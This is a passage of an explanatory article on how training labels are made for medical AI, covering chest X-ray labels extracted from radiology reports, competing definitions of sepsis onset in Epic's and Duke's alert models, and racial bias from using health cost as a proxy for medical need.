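A radiologist normally writes a report on each chest X-ray for the doctor who asked for it, so a hospital's archive of X-rays comes with expert descriptions that the hospital has already paid for. Between 2017 and 2019, three American teams used software to turn such reports into labels, and a Spanish team combined software with labelling by doctors.

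| Dataset | Source of the X-rays | X-rays | Labels | Who or what assigned them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 14 | Software |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 14 | Software, with radiologists for the test cases |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 14 | Two programs |
| PadChest | San Juan hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | over 160,000 | 193 | Doctors for 27% of reports, software for the rest |

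These datasets are attractive mainly for their size. Even the smallest is nearly three times as large as the one the Copenhagen group planned to have experts annotate. The reports can also reflect the medical history and earlier images that the Danish annotators lacked. The datasets are open to outside researchers, and anyone can use the Boston labels for free after agreeing to publish the code behind any paper and not to share the data or identify patients. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe these four collections as the basis of much current research on chest X-rays.

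### How a sentence becomes a label

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), the oldest dataset, covers eight common diseases chosen on radiologists' advice. The team searched the archive for reports that named these diseases. Two existing programs matched the reports' wording to standard medical vocabularies, so "discoid atelectasis" and "focal atelectasis" both counted as atelectasis. A radiologist verified the matches, but fluid around the heart still came under the same "effusion" label as fluid around the lungs.

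Hand-written grammar rules then discarded every disease that the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for instance, the rules applied "clear of" to all three conditions. Each remaining disease became a positive label. The labels therefore did not distinguish a suspected pneumonia from one the radiologist had ruled out. The team later added six diseases, bringing the total to 14.

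At Stanford, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, kept doubt as a separate value. Their software takes the "Impression", a summary of the key findings, and processes it in three steps:

1. It looks for mentions of each condition, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention. The rules check first for doubtful wording, then for denials, then for more doubtful wording, and a mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains the word "exclude", which would otherwise count as a denial.
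3. It combines the mentions. A single positive mention makes the label positive. Without one, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a denial makes it negative. If the radiologist did not mention the condition, the label stays blank.

The published counts put blank labels with negative ones, so a condition that nobody mentioned counts as absent.

CheXpert has 15,658 uncertain labels for pneumonia and only 4,576 positive ones, and the engineers had to decide what a model should learn from the uncertain ones. For atelectasis, counting uncertain cases as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 when they were counted as negative. For consolidation, counting them as positive gave the lowest AUC of the five methods tried. Irvin and colleagues suspect that a radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" is usually naming the most likely finding. The phrase "atelectasis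 versus consolidation" makes both labels uncertain, but radiologists who looked at the images often settled on atelectasis alone. An uncertain label can therefore mean that atelectasis is probably present but that consolidation is probably absent.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) labelled the Boston dataset with both the Stanford software and an older program, NegBio, and flagged the labels on which the two disagreed (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). Both programs used Stanford's phrase list, so the Boston dataset uses Stanford's categories too. A radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand to check the results. The phrase list caught 99% of the mentions of pneumonia, but the Stanford software recognised only 71% of the denials and 56% of the uncertain cases. Because the radiologist was a co-author of CheXpert and followed its guidelines,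 the check could show whether the software applied the scheme correctly, but not whether the scheme suited Boston.

### What one report loses

Irvin and colleagues print a sample report to show their software working correctly. In the report's last item, the radiologist noted "mild degenerative changes in the lumbar spine and old right rib fractures". The software finds "fractures" on its phrase list and, because no rule for doubt or denial applies, labels the X-ray positive for fracture.

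A doctor who reads the sentence learns that the patient broke some ribs a while ago and probably needs no treatment for them now. The label used to train a model leaves out the word "old", so it is the same label that a patient who broke ribs that morning would get. It also leaves out the changes in the spine, for which there is no category.

Earlier in the same report, the radiologist describes a net-like pattern in the lungs and offers two possible explanations, an unusual infection or long-standing scarring. The software records an opacity and an uncertain pneumonia, but leaves out the scarring because it isn't one of the 14 categories. The software applied the labels correctly in both cases, and a perfect reader restricted to the same labels would have lost the same information.

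### Fourteen categories or 193

CheXpert's categories reflect what software could extract from radiology reports. A radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports to see which observations could feasibly be extracted, and the team then chose 14 based on how common and clinically relevant they were. They followed a standard glossary of chest imaging terms where they could. They included pneumonia, even though they regarded it as a clinical diagnosis, to represent images that suggested infection.

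Keeping such a list short is practical because every category needs its own phrases for the labelling software and enough examples to learn from. ChestX-ray14 has only 227 images labelled as hernia. Reusing a list also saves work and makes results from two hospitals easier to compare. But the 14 categories are not an agreed standard. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert share only seven conditions. Of the two, only ChestX-ray14 includes emphysema and hernia, and only CheXpert includes fractures and medical devices.

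Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) drew the labels for *PadChest* from the radiologists' reports instead of starting with a list. Doctors read the sentences and created a label for each relevant thing the radiologists had described. This was feasible because radiologists repeat themselves, and the 1,000 most common sentences made up 46% of all the sentences in the archive. The doctors labelled 22,120 different sentences, and a neural network trained on them labelled the remaining reports.

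The result was 174 findings, which a radiologist can establish from the image alone, and 19 diagnoses, including pneumonia, which also depend on evidence like symptoms and blood tests. Bustos and colleagues doubt that a model can match doctors on these diagnoses from an X-ray alone. The Copenhagen team later separated findings and diagnoses similarly in its own scheme.

PadChest arranges its labels in a tree, so researchers who need broader groups can merge the narrow labels. Splitting a broad label is much harder, because dividing CheXpert's "fracture" into old and new, for example, requires going back to the reports or the images. This is a good reason to start with detailed labels, even if many are too rare to train a model on.

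### Radiologists check the labels

The developers of these datasets mostly tested their software against the text of reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, compared the labels with a radiologist's reading of the images. In ChestX-ray14, the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated.

Rafferty and Rajan did a similar check on the two newer American datasets. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images from each dataset, 20 per label for six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed.

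| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All six | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The radiologists most often changed "lung cancer" to "no finding" (18 times) or to an infection or effusion (13 times). They changed "pneumonia" to "no finding", effusion or atelectasis. When they rejected "no finding", it was usually because they saw an enlarged heart or an effusion.

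The sample gave rare and common labels equal weight, and the two radiologists contradicted each other on about a fifth of the images, so these figures don't mean that half of all the labels in the datasets are wrong. The lung cancer result is also partly an unfair measure of the datasets, because their label is "lung lesion". Rafferty and Rajan renamed it "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice, although many lesions are not cancer. But the new name can't explain the 18 images on which a radiologist saw nothing wrong.

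Much of the disagreement seems to come from the software. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The software labelled one Boston patient positive for pneumonia because of the sentence "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The Boston labels include more denials of pneumonia than positive findings, so even if only some of the missed denials become positives, they can make up a large share of the patients labelled as having the disease.

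Wrong labels do more harm in a test set than in training data, where a model can sometimes learn the right pattern despite them. Irvin and colleagues trained their model on extracted labels but tested it on 500 cases that radiologists had labelled from the images. The model outperformed all three comparison radiologists on enlarged hearts, oedema and pleural effusion. This is probably the best evidence for extraction, but the test covered only five conditions and left out pneumonia and pneumothorax, which did so badly in the later check.

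### Language models as label cleaners

Language models can interpret a sentence without a hand-written rule for each phrasing. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), in *In the Picture*, judged that these models were still of limited use for medical reports, but newer results are better. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each report from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, and asked it to mark each of the dataset's 18 categories as present or absent.

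To see which labels were better, radiologists labelled 100 reports for all 18 categories (1,800 labels). The dataset's existing labels agreed with theirs with a kappa of 0.923, compared with 0.940 for GPT-5.4 and 0.951 for a majority vote of three language models. The gain was small because the existing labels already agreed closely with the radiologists' labels.

GPT-5.4's labels for 24,434 reports matched 96.4% of the existing labels overall, but only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where kappa was 0.309. Radiologists often mention small, normal lymph nodes, and some of the existing positive labels seemed to be based only on such a mention. Other reports used the abbreviation "LAP" or gave a size without stating whether it was abnormal.

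When radiologists reviewed 99 of these disagreements, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91, so its threshold was evidently close to theirs. But the lymphadenopathy category still had no written minimum node size, and Yamagishi and colleagues recommend more explicit criteria. Without them, what counts as lymphadenopathy in the dataset depends partly on the choice of model and the instructions it is given. In this study, the model was instructed to count possible findings as present, which removed the distinction between possible and definite findings that CheXpert had been designed to keep.

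### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, a serious problem that can occur even when a label is correct on every image. If one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, a model may do well on the common kind and badly on a rarer one, and its average score will still look good.

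Pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 is a worrying example. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing an existing model's errors noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. Patients without a drain most need a warning, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

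*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found the same pattern in CheXpert, Stanford's dataset. Models were more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax if a drain was visible, even when the patient had no pneumothorax. CheXpert has a label for "support devices", but it covers more than half of the dataset and does not single out drains, so researchers who want to study the problem still have to create that category themselves. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate model to find drains and threw out the images on which that model was unsure.

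Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest three ways to find dangerous subgroups:

- Experts can define the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, perhaps following standards from a professional body. This avoids relabelling the training data, but it misses any subgroup that the experts did not think of.
- A specialist can search a model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains. Rare subgroups are easy to overlook this way.
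- A program can sort the images into clusters and compare the error rates. In the pneumothorax test, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one. The method did not reliably separate the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that take in both images and text can have good average accuracy and still fail on particular findings. The researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because ChestX-ray14's labels have known problems.

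### Which faults better extraction can mend

One report that Wang and colleagues reproduce shows two kinds of fault. The radiologist described a 2.2 cm nodule, thought it was probably a hamartoma (a benign growth), and noted that the lungs were "clear without infiltrate or effusion". The software produced two labels, "nodule" and "infiltration". The second label is a simple misreading that a good language model would probably avoid.

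The first label is correct, but a patient whose nodules were cancer that had spread to both lungs got the same one. However accurate the software is, it cannot record the difference between these patients if "nodule" is the only label available. Somebody has to decide that the difference matters and add a category. The same is true of old fractures and treated pneumothoraces.

Other information never reaches the report. Radiologists write for colleagues and may leave out what seems unimportant. In a public set of bone X-rays labelled as normal or abnormal, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the label "abnormal" on 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Radiologists also refer to earlier images. "Heart size is stable" is clear to a doctor who knows how large the heart was last time, but CheXpert's software can only mark it as uncertain. Bustos and colleagues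 label such sentences "unchanged" and tell users to fill in the finding from the patient's previous report, or to delete the label if there is no previous report.

Outsiders can make these repairs only if they can get the reports. Researchers can obtain the reports for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but those for ChestX-ray14 are not public, so anyone correcting its labels must work from the images. Other users may not hear about such work even when it is done. Some of CheXpert's creators later helped write a datasheet documenting the dataset, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the original dataset does not link to it. They have started a public database that connects 16 medical image datasets with 24 later additions, including new annotations and evidence of misleading cues such as chest drains.

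## Sepsis alerts: deciding when a patient counts as septic

If a hospital wants software to warn of an illness before it develops, somebody also has to decide when the illness began. A chest X-ray's label doesn't need a time because the image captures a single moment. Sepsis is a common example of an illness that hospitals want to predict. It is an abnormal response to infection that can make organs fail, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a warning is most useful before the staff suspect sepsis.

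No single test shows that a patient has sepsis. Doctors combine signs such as fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood results, all of which can have other causes. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that different definitions identify different patients, and that specialists who reviewed the same cases often disagreed. But Karandeep Singh, a doctor who has evaluated sepsis software, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards, though often not while it is unfolding.

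Developers train and test a sepsis model on old patient records. They cut a record off at a given hour, have the model calculate a risk from what staff had entered by then, and check whether sepsis followed. To do this, they need a rule for deciding which patients had sepsis and when it began.

### One patient under three definitions

Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospital records rarely state when a doctor began to suspect an infection, so researchers infer it from treatment. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order.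 They also required a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of how badly the organs are working, between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

American hospitals also have to follow SEP-1, a quality measure from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes. Since 2015 they have had to report how often they complete its treatment steps on time. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) applies the SEP-1 definition of sepsis by requiring two signs of general inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Onset is when the last of these signs appears.

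A third option is to use the diagnosis codes on the hospital's bill. These are easy to collect, but they don't record when sepsis began, so the developer has to take that time from something else, such as a doctor's first order.

The patient below is invented.

| Time | What happens | Onset under |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The patient arrives with a fever and a fast pulse | |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen | Billing code, timed by the first order |
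| 11:00 | The lactate result is high, which SEP-1 counts as organ dysfunction and SOFA does not | SEP-1 |
| 11:30 | A nurse gives the first dose of antibiotics | |
| 16:00 | The lungs begin to fail, adding two points to the SOFA score | Sepsis-3 |
| 19:30 | A nurse gives the second dose | |
| Day 8 | The hospital bills for sepsis | |

Suppose a model has to predict every hour whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours. At 10:00 the correct answer is yes under SEP-1, which puts onset an hour away, but no under Sepsis-3, which puts it six hours away. At 13:00 the correct answer under Sepsis-3 is yes. By then the patient has been on antibiotics for an hour and a half, and a model that has antibiotics among its inputs can use them to predict sepsis. That prediction would count as a warning three hours before onset, although it would give the doctor no new information.

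Training on the billing code rewards the model for predicting that a doctor is about to act. If the doctor had not suspected an infection until 15:00, the onset time would also have moved to 15:00, even though the patient was just as ill that morning. If nobody had taken a culture or given antibiotics, the automated version of Sepsis-3 would have counted the patient as not having sepsis.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has another definition, designed for counting cases across hospitals. A patient normally needs four days of antibiotics to meet it, so nobody can apply it while the patient is still in the emergency department.

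### Duke's choice

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, clinicians made most of these decisions. A group of them proposed a new sepsis project in 2015. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinicians worked with statisticians, data scientists and engineers on its replacement, Sepsis Watch. The hospital began using Sepsis Watch in November 2018.

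In Duke's data, a patient has sepsis once the record contains two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and one sign of organ failure. The team based this definition on SEP-1, the federal sepsis measure, and clinicians from several specialties set the thresholds and time windows. The hospital had a practical reason to follow SEP-1, because CMS was preparing to publish hospitals' results and Duke's were poor. Clinicians also thought that most failures came from treatment steps that nobody had followed up, rather than from missed cases, so they wanted software that tracked those steps.

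*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with the alternatives. Critics of Sepsis-3 say it detects sepsis late. Models trained on billing codes predict whether a patient will have sepsis at some point during the stay, which is little help to staff who must complete treatment within hours. The team also rejected qSOFA, a short version of SOFA that experts had recommended for identifying high-risk patients. When used to predict sepsis within four hours, qSOFA had an AUC of 0.481, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.756 for a simple count of inflammation signs and 0.88 for Duke's own model.

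That comparison was unfair to qSOFA because the label included two signs of inflammation, which gave an advantage to any score built from the same signs. The team also checked its definition against the CDC's and found that patients who met Duke's definition were the most likely to go on to meet the CDC's. But the team used qSOFA instead of the full SOFA score to represent Sepsis-3, so this doesn't show that Duke's definition is better than Sepsis-3 as other researchers apply it.

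The available data also affected the definition. SEP-1 counts acute breathing failure as organ dysfunction, but Duke's records did not capture it reliably, so the team left it out. A patient whose lungs were the only failing organ would not count as septic.

### How nurses used Sepsis Watch

Nurses had more influence over how Sepsis Watch was used than over how it defined sepsis. Its main users were the rapid response nurses, who treat deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A tablet showed them a black card for each patient who already met the definition and a red card for each patient with a risk score above 60%. About one in five red cards was correct. The nurse phoned the emergency doctor about every patient with a red or black card, and the doctor decided whether to treat. Clinicians decided that one nurse should ideally receive no more than four high-risk alerts an hour.

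The nurses soon began to read a patient's full record before they called the doctor, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The designers had not planned this step. Reading the record probably also made up for a weakness in the label, which does not distinguish newly failing organs from abnormal results caused by a long-standing illness. The nurses also kept notes on a paper form. The second version of the software gave them more room for comments and showed which treatments a doctor had already ordered.

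Patients had no direct part in this process. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues say that patients' interests were represented through an ethics review and the emergency department's normal care.

Once in use, Sepsis Watch could also affect its own future labels. A nurse's call may lead a doctor to order a blood culture, and that order is one of the three criteria for sepsis in Duke's data. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues warn that the software may prompt treatment for patients who would never have developed sepsis, and that anyone who retrains the model will have to allow for this.

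### Epic's label

Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, not counting students and trainees. Hospitals without that capacity can use a ready-made model from their software supplier. The most common one comes from Epic Systems. By 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using Epic's medical record software. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

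According to Singh, Epic labelled patients as septic if the hospital had billed their case as sepsis. It set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both parts of this label record what the staff did. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so two patients with the same illness could get different labels. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised were probably labelled as not septic, although they most need an alert. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could use a doctor's suspicion of sepsis to predict a label that depended on that suspicion.

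Singh said the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse the company of making a mistake in its analysis.

### The Michigan evaluations

Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), counted a patient as septic if the patient met the CDC's definition or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

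At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6 out of 100, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The Michigan label also depended on clinicians' actions, since it used diagnosis codes and courses of antibiotics. And the study counted the model's scores up to the time a patient met the definition, and by then a doctor had often started treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore asked how well the model did before anyone had acted. In 77,582 stays at the same institution, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they identified the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, this order came before the patient met the definition.

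| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and before any order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks impressive, but it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. The last row matters most to a doctor, and there the model did no better than chance. In a news release that Becker's Hospital Review quoted, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

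This explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off from the definition to the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Since the simple model didn't use orders, its AUC presumably fell because it had less data, from earlier in the illness. If this lowered the AUC of Epic's model by the same amount, it accounts for roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 drop, and the model's reliance on clinicians' actions accounts for the rest. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

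The scoring method may also have lowered the AUC. The researchers took the highest score from each stay. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition within five hours, which left little time for a high score, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic has argued that researchers should judge the model by what happens when hospitals use it. In 2021 Epic pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. After the study by Kamran and colleagues, the company again told Becker's that other organisations had published positive results with the same model. Epic's argument is reasonable, because even a mediocre alert can help if it makes staff look at a patient again. But the evidence is mixed, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that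 found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Epic has also replaced the label. It began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. A spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that the company now used the Sepsis-3 definition, which did not exist when Epic developed the first model, and that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose the definition. Hospitals can adjust the new model using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

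Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025, with Sepsis-3 as the label. The new model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. That is much higher than the old model's 0.47 in the earlier Michigan study, although the studies differed in their patients and definitions of sepsis.

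False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the published accuracy figures exclude patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at another.

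### Label, hospital or threshold

Epic's original figures and Michigan's 0.63 came from different hospitals, though the gap between them is often blamed on the label. The label's early onset does not fully explain the gap. If Epic had counted only scores from before a clinician intervened, its test would have resembled the hardest one that Kamran and colleagues ran, and its result should have been worse than Michigan's. Something else must have raised Epic's figures, such as easier patients, the choice of billed cases or scores from after the first order.

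Comparisons within one hospital give better evidence about the label. Kamran and colleagues tested one model at one hospital, and its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on which scores they counted. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi, in *JAMA Network Open*, tested a locally trained model against different definitions of sepsis and found that its accuracy and warning time varied considerably.

A model's AUC also depends on the hospital where it is tested. The old Epic model's AUC varied by 0.19 across the four health systems in the 2026 study, although the researchers used the same definition of sepsis at all of them. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it during a complicated stay. The new model did worst at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist hospitals, where onset tended to come later.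 AUC can also be higher simply because many of the patients are obviously not septic. The AUC of Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, rose from 0.88 to 0.94 when the team tested it on all emergency department patients instead of only those who were admitted. These differences make it hard to say whether Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's new model, even though its published figures are generally higher.

Thresholds explain less than Epic has implied. Responding to a different study in 2023, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own threshold and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. This is true, and the choice affects how many cases a hospital misses and how many false alarms it gets. But the AUC covers all possible thresholds, so a different setting could not have changed the 0.63 or the 0.47. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended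 range of 5 to 8. The new model makes local testing more important, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

It isn't clear how much of the new model's improvement comes from its label, because Epic also changed the type of model and added local adjustment. The 2026 study also used Sepsis-3 as the reference standard, which favours a model trained on Sepsis-3 over one trained on billing data. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to train the same type of model on the same patients with each definition, then test both on cases that doctors had reviewed.

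The new label still depends on treatment. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not include untreated sepsis, because their definition requires cultures and antibiotics. This also limits their check for unfairness, which found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Black patients made up 43% of encounters but only 30% of the sepsis cases. They may have had less sepsis, perhaps because they were younger, or doctors may have tested and treated them less often. In the second case, patients whose sepsis was missed would be labeled non-septic, and the model would be marked correct for not raising an alert.

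## Health cost used as a measure of medical need

Epic's first sepsis model learned from hospital bills, but it predicted an illness. Other models in American healthcare predict the size of the bill. Health systems use these predictions to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so a hospital with tens of thousands of patients has to decide who gets it.

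In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the inputs, target and scores of one of these models and found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The paper does not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sells Impact Pro to hospitals.

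### Why the developer predicted cost

Ideally, the model would predict how much each patient would gain from the programme. Records can't show this directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. The records contain no single measure of need either, but they do include what insurers paid, and sick people generally cost more than healthy ones.

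The model predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race. Predicting cost also made commercial sense, because hospitals had begun to sign contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of expensive care. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and standard in the industry. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

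### Two equally ill patients

The fault is easier to see in symbols. Suppose that a patient's recorded cost is

C = N × A + ε

Here N (need) is the price of all the care the patient should have in a year, and A (access) is the share of that care the patient gets. The last term, ε (noise), is random variation that averages to zero, such as an unusually expensive scan. A model can't predict the noise, so the best it can learn is N × A.

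Take two patients who are equally ill but have different access to care.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Need (N) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Access (A) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Expected cost (N × A) | $15,000 | $12,000 |

If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $15,000, only the first patient gets in. The second would have to need $25,000 of care to reach the same predicted cost, because 25,000 × 0.60 = 15,000. In general, when two patients have the same predicted cost, the ratio of their needs is the inverse of the ratio of their access. Here the ratio of needs is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, so the second patient has to need 25% more care than the first.

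Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because a patient's appointments and spending last year reflect their access to care, and a model can use them to predict that the second patient will cost less.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the differences in access. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, which affect poorer patients more. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care.

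Black patients in the study cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Since their average cost was $8,442, equally ill white patients would have cost about $10,200. Black patients therefore had roughly 82% of the access that white patients had, and by the formula they would have to be about 21% sicker to get the same score. This rough estimate is close to what the researchers found.

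### The illness gap

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored at or above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

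The researchers estimated how this affected access to the programme by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

UnitedHealth defended the score as only one input, and in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company stressed the importance of the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. But doctors in the study did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions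 within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Why accuracy checks missed it

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked for racial bias by comparing these costs would have passed the model.

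The methods that the chest X-ray teams used to improve their labels would not have helped either, because adding up payments involves no image to interpret and no disagreement to settle. Correcting billing errors or averaging over more patients reduces ε but leaves N × A unchanged. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced the difference in access more closely.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) concludes that someone has to state what the model should predict and then test the model against that. The hospital already had the data for the test the playbook recommends, which is to rank patients by score and compare groups at each score level on a separate measure of need, such as chronic conditions.

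### Three targets compared

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The middle columns give the percentage of all patients' costs or conditions that this group accounted for. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
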